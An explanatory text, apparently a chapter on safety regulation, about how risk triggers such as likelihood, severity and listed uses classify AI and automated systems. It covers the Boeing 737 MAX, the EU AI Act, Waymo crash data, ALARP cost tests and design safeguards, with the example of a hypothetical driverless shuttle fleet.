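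Cox also objects that the ratings are too coarse. One "remote" event can be a thousand times more likely than another, but the matrix gives both the same likelihood rating. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They work worst when severe events are rare and common events are mild, as is usual in practice, and Cox showed that they can then be worse than choosing at random. A manager also can't decide how to spend a budget from the ratings alone, because they don't include what each remedy costs or how much risk it removes.

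A government may reasonably want to be especially cautious about catastrophes, even unlikely ones, but that can't justify treating a $10 million loss so differently from a $9 million one. Cox's mathematical argument proves that matrices can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they lead real organisations to make worse decisions than they would have made without them.

For software, the Pentagon's standard replaces the estimate of likelihood with the amount of control the software has. Software that can kill and acts without anyone being able to step in gets the strictest analysis and testing. The shuttle's pedestrian detector would be in this group, though the company would still have to decide whether a remote operator really has time to step in.

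### Assumptions about pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how much can depend on such a decision. The plane's flight-control software included MCAS, a conventionally programmed function that used no machine learning. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. The pilots lost control of both planes, and 346 people died.

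During development, Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. In the accidents, the pilots had to work out what was wrong while the control column shook and several warnings went off at once.

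Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. According to a 2020 US House committee report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later increased how far the function could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Because the failure was in the lower class, Boeing did not have to carry out two detailed studies of how faults arise and combine. Indonesian investigators, who examined the first crash, explained that only hazardous and catastrophic failures required these studies. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. Boeing did not mention MCAS in the pilots' manual, and pilots moving from the older 737 needed no simulator training. Before the aircraft could fly again, the Federal Aviation Administration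 (FAA) required MCAS to compare two sensors, limited how often it could activate, and required simulator training for pilots.

Besides the classification, the Indonesian investigators found that a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records contributed to the crash. Still, the 737 MAX is strong evidence that a trigger can fail even when engineers follow a mature standard, because the standard let them rely on pilots to prevent an accident without testing pilots under realistic conditions. The shuttle company makes the same kind of assumption when it claims C2 for its attendants.

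Another weakness was that the FAA had no rule requiring it to ground a fleet when the estimated risk was high enough. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

### High-risk systems under EU law

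The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online summary, gives scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan as examples of high-risk uses.

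*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026. A safety component is still a part that "fulfils a safety function", or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The amendment adds that a part fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

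Legislators said they changed the definition because it risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The exception for dangerous failures limits the effect of that change. Software that a company describes as a convenience feature is still a safety component if its failure could hurt people.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give examples of how the harm a failure could cause determines whether AI is a safety component. AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because a failure would only leave them cold or with a higher bill. A lane-keeping system sold as a comfort feature is a safety component because it could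 steer into another car. The Commission wants the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility, but doesn't say how probable it must be.

The draft predates the amendment, although its interpretation of "safety function" was already much the same. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance-software company, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not settle disputes, because the guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

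Some safety laws that require outside assessment let a manufacturer assess its own product instead if it follows official European standards. In the European Commission's interpretation, the AI stays in the high-risk class even if the manufacturer chooses this option. The amendment confirms that manufacturers can still choose it when the AI is in that class. It also excludes from that class products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

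Most of the Act does not apply directly to the shuttle's pedestrian detector, even though the detector is a safety component, because vehicles are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. When the EU writes new technical rules for vehicles, it must take the Act's requirements into account. Until then, the shuttle company must follow existing vehicle law, which already requires approval before a driverless vehicle goes on sale. The EU moved machinery into Section B in 2026 and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

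The amendment also postponed the duties, which apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), legislators blamed the delay partly on a lack of technical standards, since only one had appeared by October 2026.

Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a diagnostic program in July 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. A company that retrains its program every three months will have to judge each time whether the change is significant, and the amendment provides no criterion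 for this.

### Harm that is foreseeable and reproducible

The same amendment added a prohibition to the Act that has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This trigger does not depend on a failure rate or a list of uses. Users cause much of this harm intentionally rather than by accident, but the test for developers is still relevant because it covers those who never wanted their system to produce such images.

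A developer breaks the rule if the images are the system's intended purpose. It also does so if two conditions hold together:

- The system's design, training or features make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that people observe or report.

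The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. Its examples include filters, refusal training and limits on use. A developer cannot avoid the duty to add safeguards by saying it did not intend the result, and it does not need to wait for a regulator to list its product.

Suppose a similar test applied to the shuttles. The company could foresee that its detector would miss some people at dusk. It is harder to say whether the outcome is reproducible. Anyone can give an image generator the same request again and see what happens, but a detection failure may not recur when someone repeats the test. A regulator would have to accept a rate as proof, such as three misses in a thousand staged crossings. Because the test sets no number in advance, the regulator would also have to decide what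 "reliably" means for a safeguard that works 99.9% of the time.

### Government AI in the United States and Canada

The US and Canadian governments have each set criteria for when their own use of AI requires safeguards. In the US, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies. Under it, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including control of vehicles and robots that could seriously injure people. That presumption would cover the shuttles if a federal agency ran them on a military hospital's grounds, but not if a private company ran them in a town.

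Agencies had a year to put the required safeguards in place and must stop using high-impact AI that lacks them. An agency's head of AI can waive a requirement in writing, for example because meeting it would increase overall risk or hinder critical operations. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they leave the decision with the organisation that wants to use the system.

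Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to fill in a questionnaire about the system and the people affected before it automates a decision, such as one about a benefit or a permit. The score determines which of four impact levels applies, from I, where effects are small, brief and easy to reverse, to IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Effects on health count, but the directive covers only administrative decisions, so it would not apply to a government shuttle that ran someone over.

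The triggers lead to quite different safeguards:

| Trigger | Testing before use | Monitoring in use | Training | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, levels A to D | Stricter at higher levels | Required at every level | Does not depend on the level | Does not depend on the level |
| EU high-risk, full duties | Required | Required, with reports of serious incidents | Required for people who oversee the system | A person must be able to oversee and override the system |
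| EU high-risk, vehicles and machinery | Left to vehicle and machinery law | Left to vehicle and machinery law | Left to vehicle and machinery law | Left to vehicle and machinery law |
| EU foreseeable-outcome test | Not specified; safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome | Developer must correct known misuse | Not specified | Not specified |
| US high-impact | Required | Required | Required for people who operate the system | Human oversight, and a route of appeal where appropriate |
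| Canada, level I | Required | Required | None | None before the decision |
| Canada, level II | Required | Required | Written documentation | None before the decision |
| Canada, level III | Required | Required | Courses | A person makes the final decision |
| Canada, level IV | Required | Required | Repeated courses, with proof of completion | A person makes the final decision |

The Canadian scoring gives credit for planned safeguards. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce risk, it may deduct 15% from its impact score. This would move a system that scored 55% from level III to level II, where no person needs to make the final decision, because its score would fall below 50%. The measures may well justify the lower level, but the department grants itself the credit by answering its own questionnaire before the system is in use. The shuttle company's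 credit for its attendants has the same weakness.

### Whether the EU list is too broad or too narrow

Most criticism of the EU's approach concerns Annex III, under which a system's stated use is enough to make it high-risk. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm imagines a maths teacher who builds a weekly quiz that sets each pupil homework at the right level. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes. The tool fits the wording of Annex III because it evaluates what pupils have learned and steers what they learn next. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that an American entrepreneur with a similar product would not enter the European market for this reason.

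The Act lets a provider exempt a listed system if it decides that the system poses no significant risk of harm, writes down its reasons and registers the system. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted, and software that tracks each pupil's weaknesses might well do that. The critics have a good point about proportion. A wrong homework sheet does little damage, yet from December 2027 the quiz could be subject to duties that the Act does not directly impose on a driverless shuttle. There is some reason for the difference, since vehicles already have strict laws of their own and homework software does not.

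Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real", and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time.

Other critics worry about what the list leaves out. In September 2023, while legislators were negotiating the Act, more than a hundred civil-society organisations urged them to drop the exemption, arguing that it would let developers decide whether the rules applied to them. The final version kept the exemption, along with the duties to document and register. The 2026 amendment simplified registration but still lets developers make the assessment, which authorities can ask to see.

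Cabral's *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act* objects to using a list at all. Cabral argues that even the Act's faster procedure for changing the list fails to protect people's rights or give businesses legal certainty, and that full legislation may be too slow. Cabral would have preferred a general test, under which new systems could count as high-risk without an amendment to the law. Such a test would cover an unforeseen use from its first day. But it would also leave the maths teacher less sure of the answer than a list does, so businesses might not gain the certainty Cabral wants for them.

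In *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence*, Ebers (2024) concludes that the Act over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others because it lacks a proper comparison of risks with benefits, relies on little empirical evidence and uses closed categories. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, publicised the study, emphasising over-regulation and compliance costs. Nobody can yet test these predictions against experience, because the high-risk duties do not apply until the end of 2027.

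### Likelihood, severity and listed uses compared

A trigger based on likelihood puts the effort where harm is most frequent, but only if someone can measure the frequency, which is often impossible. At 20 km/h, the shuttle fleet runs for 100,000 hours a year. By the rule of three, the company would have to run the fleet for three years without a dangerous failure or a software change to show that it meets even the loosest limit for level 1 in IEC 61508. For the loosest limit of level 4, it would need 3,000 years.

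Companies can also easily manipulate likelihood triggers by choosing a convenient unit, such as risk per trip instead of harmful failures per year. Or a company could start with five shuttles, receive a low rating because it expects one failure every five years, and then add forty-five more shuttles without repeating the assessment.

Severity is easier to judge in advance than likelihood, which is why medical device makers must assume that their software will fail when they choose its safety class. A trigger based on severity alone overlooks harm that is mild but common. If a fleet of automated shuttles brakes too sharply and bruises a hundred passengers a year, the severity rating stays the same because each injury is minor. Companies usually manipulate severity ratings by assuming that someone will step in to prevent the harm, as when Boeing assumed that pilots would correct MCAS. A regulator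 can prevent this by requiring companies to rate each failure as though nobody will step in. However, almost every machine that moves would then need the strictest level of safeguards, including machines with supervisors who really can stop them.

A list of uses requires no estimate of risk, so a small company can read it and tell whether its system is covered, and an authority can enforce it without statistical expertise. But a list doesn't account for how well a system works, so the providers of an excellent CV-sorting tool and a terrible one have the same duties. It also misses uses that its drafters did not think of. Companies can also avoid the list through the purpose they declare. For products, the EU limits this problem by asking what happens if the AI fails. Annex III has no equivalent test. It depends on what the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, technical documents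 and advertising, so a company can keep a general-purpose tool off the list by not promoting it for any listed use, even if many customers use it that way.

Whichever trigger applies, the first classification rests on assumptions that may later prove wrong. Suppose the shuttle company claims C2 for its attendants, but its records later show that they stopped the shuttle in time in only 14 of the first 20 braking failures. That is 70%, short of the 90% that C2 requires. The hazard therefore belongs in C3 and the braking function needs level D, even though neither the shuttle nor its software has changed.

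## How much risk may remain

Even with level D brakes, the shuttles will eventually injure someone, so somebody has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. Regulators and engineers mainly use four tests:

- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth.
- The system is no worse than the one it replaces. For the shuttles, that might be a minibus service with professional drivers.
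- The system is better than human performance on average. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.
- The system is at least as safe as a careful and competent driver, who is none of those things.

Suppose that over 2 million km a year, average drivers would cause six harmful events, the old minibus drivers four, and careful and competent drivers three. A fleet that causes five does better than average drivers but worse than the other two groups. A fleet that causes two does better than all three groups, but can still fail the ALARP test if the company has turned down a cheap safeguard that would have prevented one of those events.

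Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers also requires choosing which harms to count. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that developers usually compare death rates but should also consider injuries and whether the cars put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk.

### The cost of a safeguard

Under British law, an employer can refuse a practicable safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner's death. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Under its rules of thumb, which come from the nuclear industry, an employer may have to adopt a safeguard that costs up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten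 times for high ones.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a value in 2003 prices for preventing each kind of harm. The shuttle fleet expects two harmful failures a year, or twenty in ten years. Suppose they have these results:

| Harm | Number in ten years | Value of preventing one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | £1,336,800 | £1,336,800 |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | 2 | £207,200 | £414,400 |
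| Serious injury | 7 | £20,500 | £143,500 |
| Slight injury | 10 | £300 | £3,000 |
| All | 20 | | £1,897,700 |

Thermal cameras that prevented half of this harm would be worth about £950,000. If they cost £60,000 per shuttle, the company would pay £3 million, or 3.2 times the benefit. It could refuse to fit them if it only has to spend up to twice the benefit on a safeguard, but not if it has to spend up to ten times.

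HSE regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The 20,000 people who ride the shuttles or share the streets with them face an average yearly risk of 1 in 200,000. That is between the two limits, so the company and the regulator could reasonably disagree about the cameras.

The answer also depends heavily on the number of deaths, which is the hardest figure to estimate. If the fleet killed two people in ten years instead of one, the cameras would cost only 1.9 times their benefit, and the company would have to fit them even under the lower limit.

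HSE does not let companies use this arithmetic to justify an intolerable risk. They also cannot use it to reject established good practice, unless they have an alternative that is clearly at least as effective. If shuttle operators generally fitted thermal cameras, a company could not cite the £3 million as a reason to leave them out.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The principles should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

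The draft sets "careful and competent" driving as the minimum standard, which it places above the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard, since the law already expects humans to be careful and competent. Companies objected that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. The department agreed and added that a stricter rule would delay the safety benefits.

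The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, and crashes can be counted only after a vehicle is on the road. The draft instead contains ten principles, mostly about behaviour. For example, vehicles should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and interact safely with the people most at risk. They should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

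The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This is reasonable for people, because an examiner who watches a learner stop for ten pedestrians can be fairly sure that the learner would also recognise one in a dark coat. But a shuttle that fails to detect one pedestrian in a thousand has a 90% chance of stopping correctly for a hundred in a row. It could easily pass a test of behaviour, and the fault would show up only in the statistics that the department leaves for its annual monitoring.

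### The argument for early release

Waiting for a safer vehicle has a cost too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents research by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, whose argument has four premises:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people, including more than 37,000 in the US in 2016.
2. Over the same distance, a car that is safer than the average driver kills fewer.
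3. Automated cars improve with experience, so they become very safe sooner if they go on sale sooner.
4. Holding cars back until they are nearly perfect costs more lives than the better cars later save.

Regulators should allow self-driving cars once they are safer than the average driver. Kalra and Groves compared early release with waiting for nearly perfect cars in 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and save 580,000.

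Faster learning seems to explain only part of that difference. Early release brings nearly perfect cars forward by just five years, from 2040 to 2035. Much of the gain probably comes from replacing human drivers twenty years earlier, so the result depends on how long a nearly perfect car would take to develop.

Faster learning also doesn't require a mass launch. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes how companies commonly start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing alarming happens. Waymo did this, so it never had to choose between a mass launch at 10% better than human drivers and a twenty-year wait. In its first 7.1 million driverless miles, it had 80% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks, according to research summarised in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

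A car that is safer than the average driver can still be more dangerous than a careful one. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of the distance and cause 40% of the deaths. Everyone else then has a death rate 37% below average, so a car that is 10% safer than average would have a death rate about 40% higher than theirs. Total deaths would still fall if the cars replaced good and bad driving in equal proportion, but a careful driver who switched would be at greater risk.

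Even a fall in total deaths may not settle who should bear the risk. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that one group's gain in safety may come at another's expense. Swerving more readily, for instance, could save ten passengers but kill five more pedestrians. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that a vehicle that minimises its own risk may increase the risk to others, so software can produce such a result without anyone intending it. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, haven't chosen to use a robotaxi, and *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that people's exposure to risk should depend on how vulnerable they are and whether they chose or consented to it.

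Supporters of early release can reply that pedestrians never consented to drunk drivers either. This is a good answer if the pedestrians' own risk falls, but not if it rises while passengers become safer.

Kalra thought regulators should probably wait to release a car until it was somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this had no influence on the research.

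### The argument for waiting

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will occur. Under the mild version in the UN's Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to robotaxis, this supports extra safeguards but not necessarily a ban. The argument for keeping them off the road needs stronger premises:

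1. Driverless fleets could cause serious harm in ways that nobody has foreseen.
2. The available evidence cannot rule this out.
3. When a possible harm is serious and uncertain, those who would impose the risk must show that it is acceptable.
4. Waiting costs less than the harm it might prevent.

Unforeseen harm is more worrying in a fleet of self-driving cars than among human drivers, who make mistakes separately, because the cars share software and one fault can affect all of them on the same day. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that many Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. A fleet's average crash rate before such an event is of little use in predicting how its cars will behave during it.

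But no amount of driving can rule out every unforeseen failure, so regulators who demand certainty will never approve anything. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that rules based on an absolute idea of safety could prevent automated driving, because developers can reduce its risks but never eliminate them. Supporters of precaution can avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would be enough to approve ten vehicles, and then a hundred.

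Their weakest premise is that waiting does little harm. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo estimated that, at 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. If that is right, suspending the service for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes.

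A new company can't make the same calculation, because nobody yet knows whether its cars prevent crashes or cause them. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a new company than for one with a long, good record. A gradual launch deals with both kinds of uncertainty, since it exposes few people at first and still produces evidence.

### Waymo's crash rates

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crashes with human benchmarks appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo's own researchers led the study, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The British consultation cites the study's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes.

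*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study published in July 2026, compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same cities and years. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Driverless operators had to report even trivial bumps at the time, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

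Waymo has since extended its own comparison to 271.3 million miles:

| Source | Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Reportable to police | 64 | 68% | 59% to 75% |
| Waymo | Any injury | About 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | About 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. Errors in the human benchmark could matter more. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

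Estimates of crash reduction can vary widely with the method used. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The figures cover different types of crashes and different periods, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as police-reportable may also contribute to the gap.

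Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because having fewer people in cars means fewer injuries but isn't evidence of better driving. Jang, who studied all US driverless operators, found that about half of their driverless crashes involved a vehicle with nobody inside. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, and in 66% of the human ones. Among the driverless crashes with someone on board, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%.

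These problems are too small to account for the whole reduction. On surface streets in the cities it serves, Waymo very probably causes fewer injuries than average human drivers would. It also has 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists, which largely answers the objection that passengers gain at other people's expense. But the evidence covers only Waymo, because its competitors don't publish their mileage.

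These figures also don't show that Waymo meets the careful and competent standard. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far those people drive. The nearest substitute is a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims from people driving recent cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. The recent cars had better safety equipment than average, but some of their drivers were still drunk or distracted.

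Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison with human drivers for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human traffic would kill about three people over the distance Waymo has driven. An equally dangerous fleet would still have a 16% chance of killing no more than one person over that distance. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes can't include new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

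### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. KQED reports that the child had stepped into the street from behind an SUV. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. Federal safety regulators and accident investigators opened inquiries.

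Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have prevented a much worse injury. A fully attentive driver is also a more demanding benchmark than the average human, who is sometimes distracted.

However, Waymo's claim is about a human "in this same situation", and a careful driver might have avoided that situation by driving more slowly past a school with parents' cars at the kerb. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists both awareness of risk and the ability to avoid collisions among the qualities a benchmark driver model needs.

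The Waymo would have stopped in time if it had been driving slightly slower, at 15 mph, when the child appeared at the same distance. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from just under 16 mph. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that many human drivers would have been going faster. The car therefore probably did better than an average driver would have, but perhaps not as well as a careful one.

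### When a good average hides a known fault

Although one collision is weak evidence about a fleet's average safety, a good average doesn't show that a particular fault is acceptable. This matters most when a company knows about a recurring fault and could correct it. Austin's school district, for example, alleged that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times within a few months.

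Suppose the shuttle company discovers that its detector's weakness at dusk causes 0.8 of the fleet's 2 harmful failures a year, although only a tenth of the driving takes place then. The old minibus drivers would cause 4 harmful events a year, including 0.4 at dusk. The shuttles are safer on average, which is a good reason to keep them running during the rest of the day, but at dusk they are twice as dangerous as the minibuses. Replacing every shuttle with a minibus would double the harm, while using minibuses only at dusk would reduce it from 2 events a year to 1.6.

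The ALARP test also requires a repair. At the average value of harm in the cost example, preventing eight harmful failures over ten years is worth about £760,000. If retraining and testing the detector costs £500,000, the repair is worth more than it costs, and the company can't argue that the cost is disproportionate. For a company with only five shuttles, the same repair would cost 6.6 times its benefit, and the company might be able to refuse. Correcting software costs about the same for five vehicles as for five thousand, so as a company's fleet grows, it becomes harder to justify leaving a known fault in place.

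The company can reasonably take time to test the repair, because a hurried update might introduce a worse fault. In the meantime, it can use minibuses at dusk or limit the shuttles to walking pace. If it does neither and relies on its good average safety record, a court could find it reckless.

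## Designing the system for safety, and the standards that guide it

The shuttle company could deal with its detector's weakness at dusk in several ways. It could move the shuttles onto a fenced lane, lower their speed, fit a chime to warn pedestrians, or ask its operators to watch more closely. Safety engineers rank such options in an order of preference:

1. Remove the hazard, for instance by keeping shuttles and pedestrians apart.
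2. Contain it by design, so that a failure does less damage or another part of the system stops it in time.
3. Warn the people at risk.
4. Rely on people to follow procedures and step in.

A fence works even if nobody is paying attention, but a chime works only if the pedestrian hears it, understands it and has time to move. A 2022 systematic review of workplace safety measures by Johnny Dyreborg and colleagues supports the ranking. It found that engineering controls prevented more injuries than attempts to change individual workers' behaviour, though it did not cover learned software. The EU's AI Act uses much the same order for high-risk systems. Providers must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the remaining risks, and then inform and train users.

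*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous shuttle bus on a dedicated, isolated track, which wouldn't need sophisticated AI to recognise its surroundings. But the town may have no room for such a track, and if the shuttle can't reach the hospital, some passengers will drive there instead. Engineers move down the list of options when a better one is impractical, and they usually combine several.

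### Limiting where and how fast the shuttles drive

A company can remove some hazards by not operating where they arise. It first states the operating conditions as limits a machine can measure, such as streets, light levels and rainfall. It then gives each shuttle a way to detect that it is about to cross a limit, and specifies what the shuttle must do next. At dusk, a light sensor on the roof could signal the shuttle to finish its trip at the next stop, where a minibus takes over. Dusk accounts for 0.8 harmful failures a year. Without them, the shuttles' rate would fall from 1 per million km to about 0.67 over the remaining 1.8 million km.

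This works because light is easy to measure, but no sensor can detect that the shuttle is about to meet a kind of pedestrian that was not in its training data.

A speed limit makes a shuttle less dangerous without relying on it to recognise anything. Suppose a shuttle takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It stops in about 6 metres from 20 km/h and about 11 metres from 30 km/h. If a child runs out 8 metres ahead, the slower shuttle stops about 2 metres short, while the faster one hits the child at about 20 km/h.

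### Redundancy

Redundancy means fitting a second part that can do the job if the first one fails. Two brake circuits protect a shuttle against one leaking hose. Three speed sensors also make it possible to identify a faulty one, because the other two still agree.

Copying software doesn't help in the same way, because two copies of one detector will miss the same pedestrian in the same picture. Engineers therefore try diversity, using different algorithms, sensors, training data or development teams. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They ran a million test cases on each of 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile-defence system, written by students at two universities. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than if their failures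 had been independent, because some cases were hard for everyone.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect the same of learned components. They cite evidence that a group of different perception systems is more reliable than its individual members, but they see no feasible way to prove that the systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe it. So even if the company doubles the number of detectors, it can't justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they would fail together.

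### Abstaining when uncertain

A detector usually gives each object a score as well as a label. Designers can set a threshold for the score, below which the shuttle slows down, treats the object as a person, or asks an operator for help instead of acting on the label.

Suppose that in a million encounters with pedestrians the detector makes 100 dangerous errors, 60 of them with low scores, and that a threshold that catches those 60 also catches 10,000 encounters in which the detector was right. The shuttles would slow down unnecessarily about 167 times for each error caught. That is reasonable if slowing down takes a few seconds, but probably not if it means an emergency stop. The threshold misses the other 40 errors because they have high scores. A learned component can give a high score to something quite unlike its training examples, so abstaining can't be the only protection.

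Frequent changes in a system's output can also be a sign of uncertainty. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the victim was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched back and forth between labelling her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. Designers could have made the car slow down whenever the label of an object ahead kept changing, since braking for an obstacle doesn't require identifying it.

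### A simple monitor that overrides a complex component

A runtime monitor uses that fact. On a shuttle, it could work like this:

1. The learned components identify the objects on the street and plan a path.
2. A separate program, with its own radar, measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and calculates whether the shuttle can still stop in time.
3. If the margin is too small, the monitor applies the brakes, whatever path the main software has planned.
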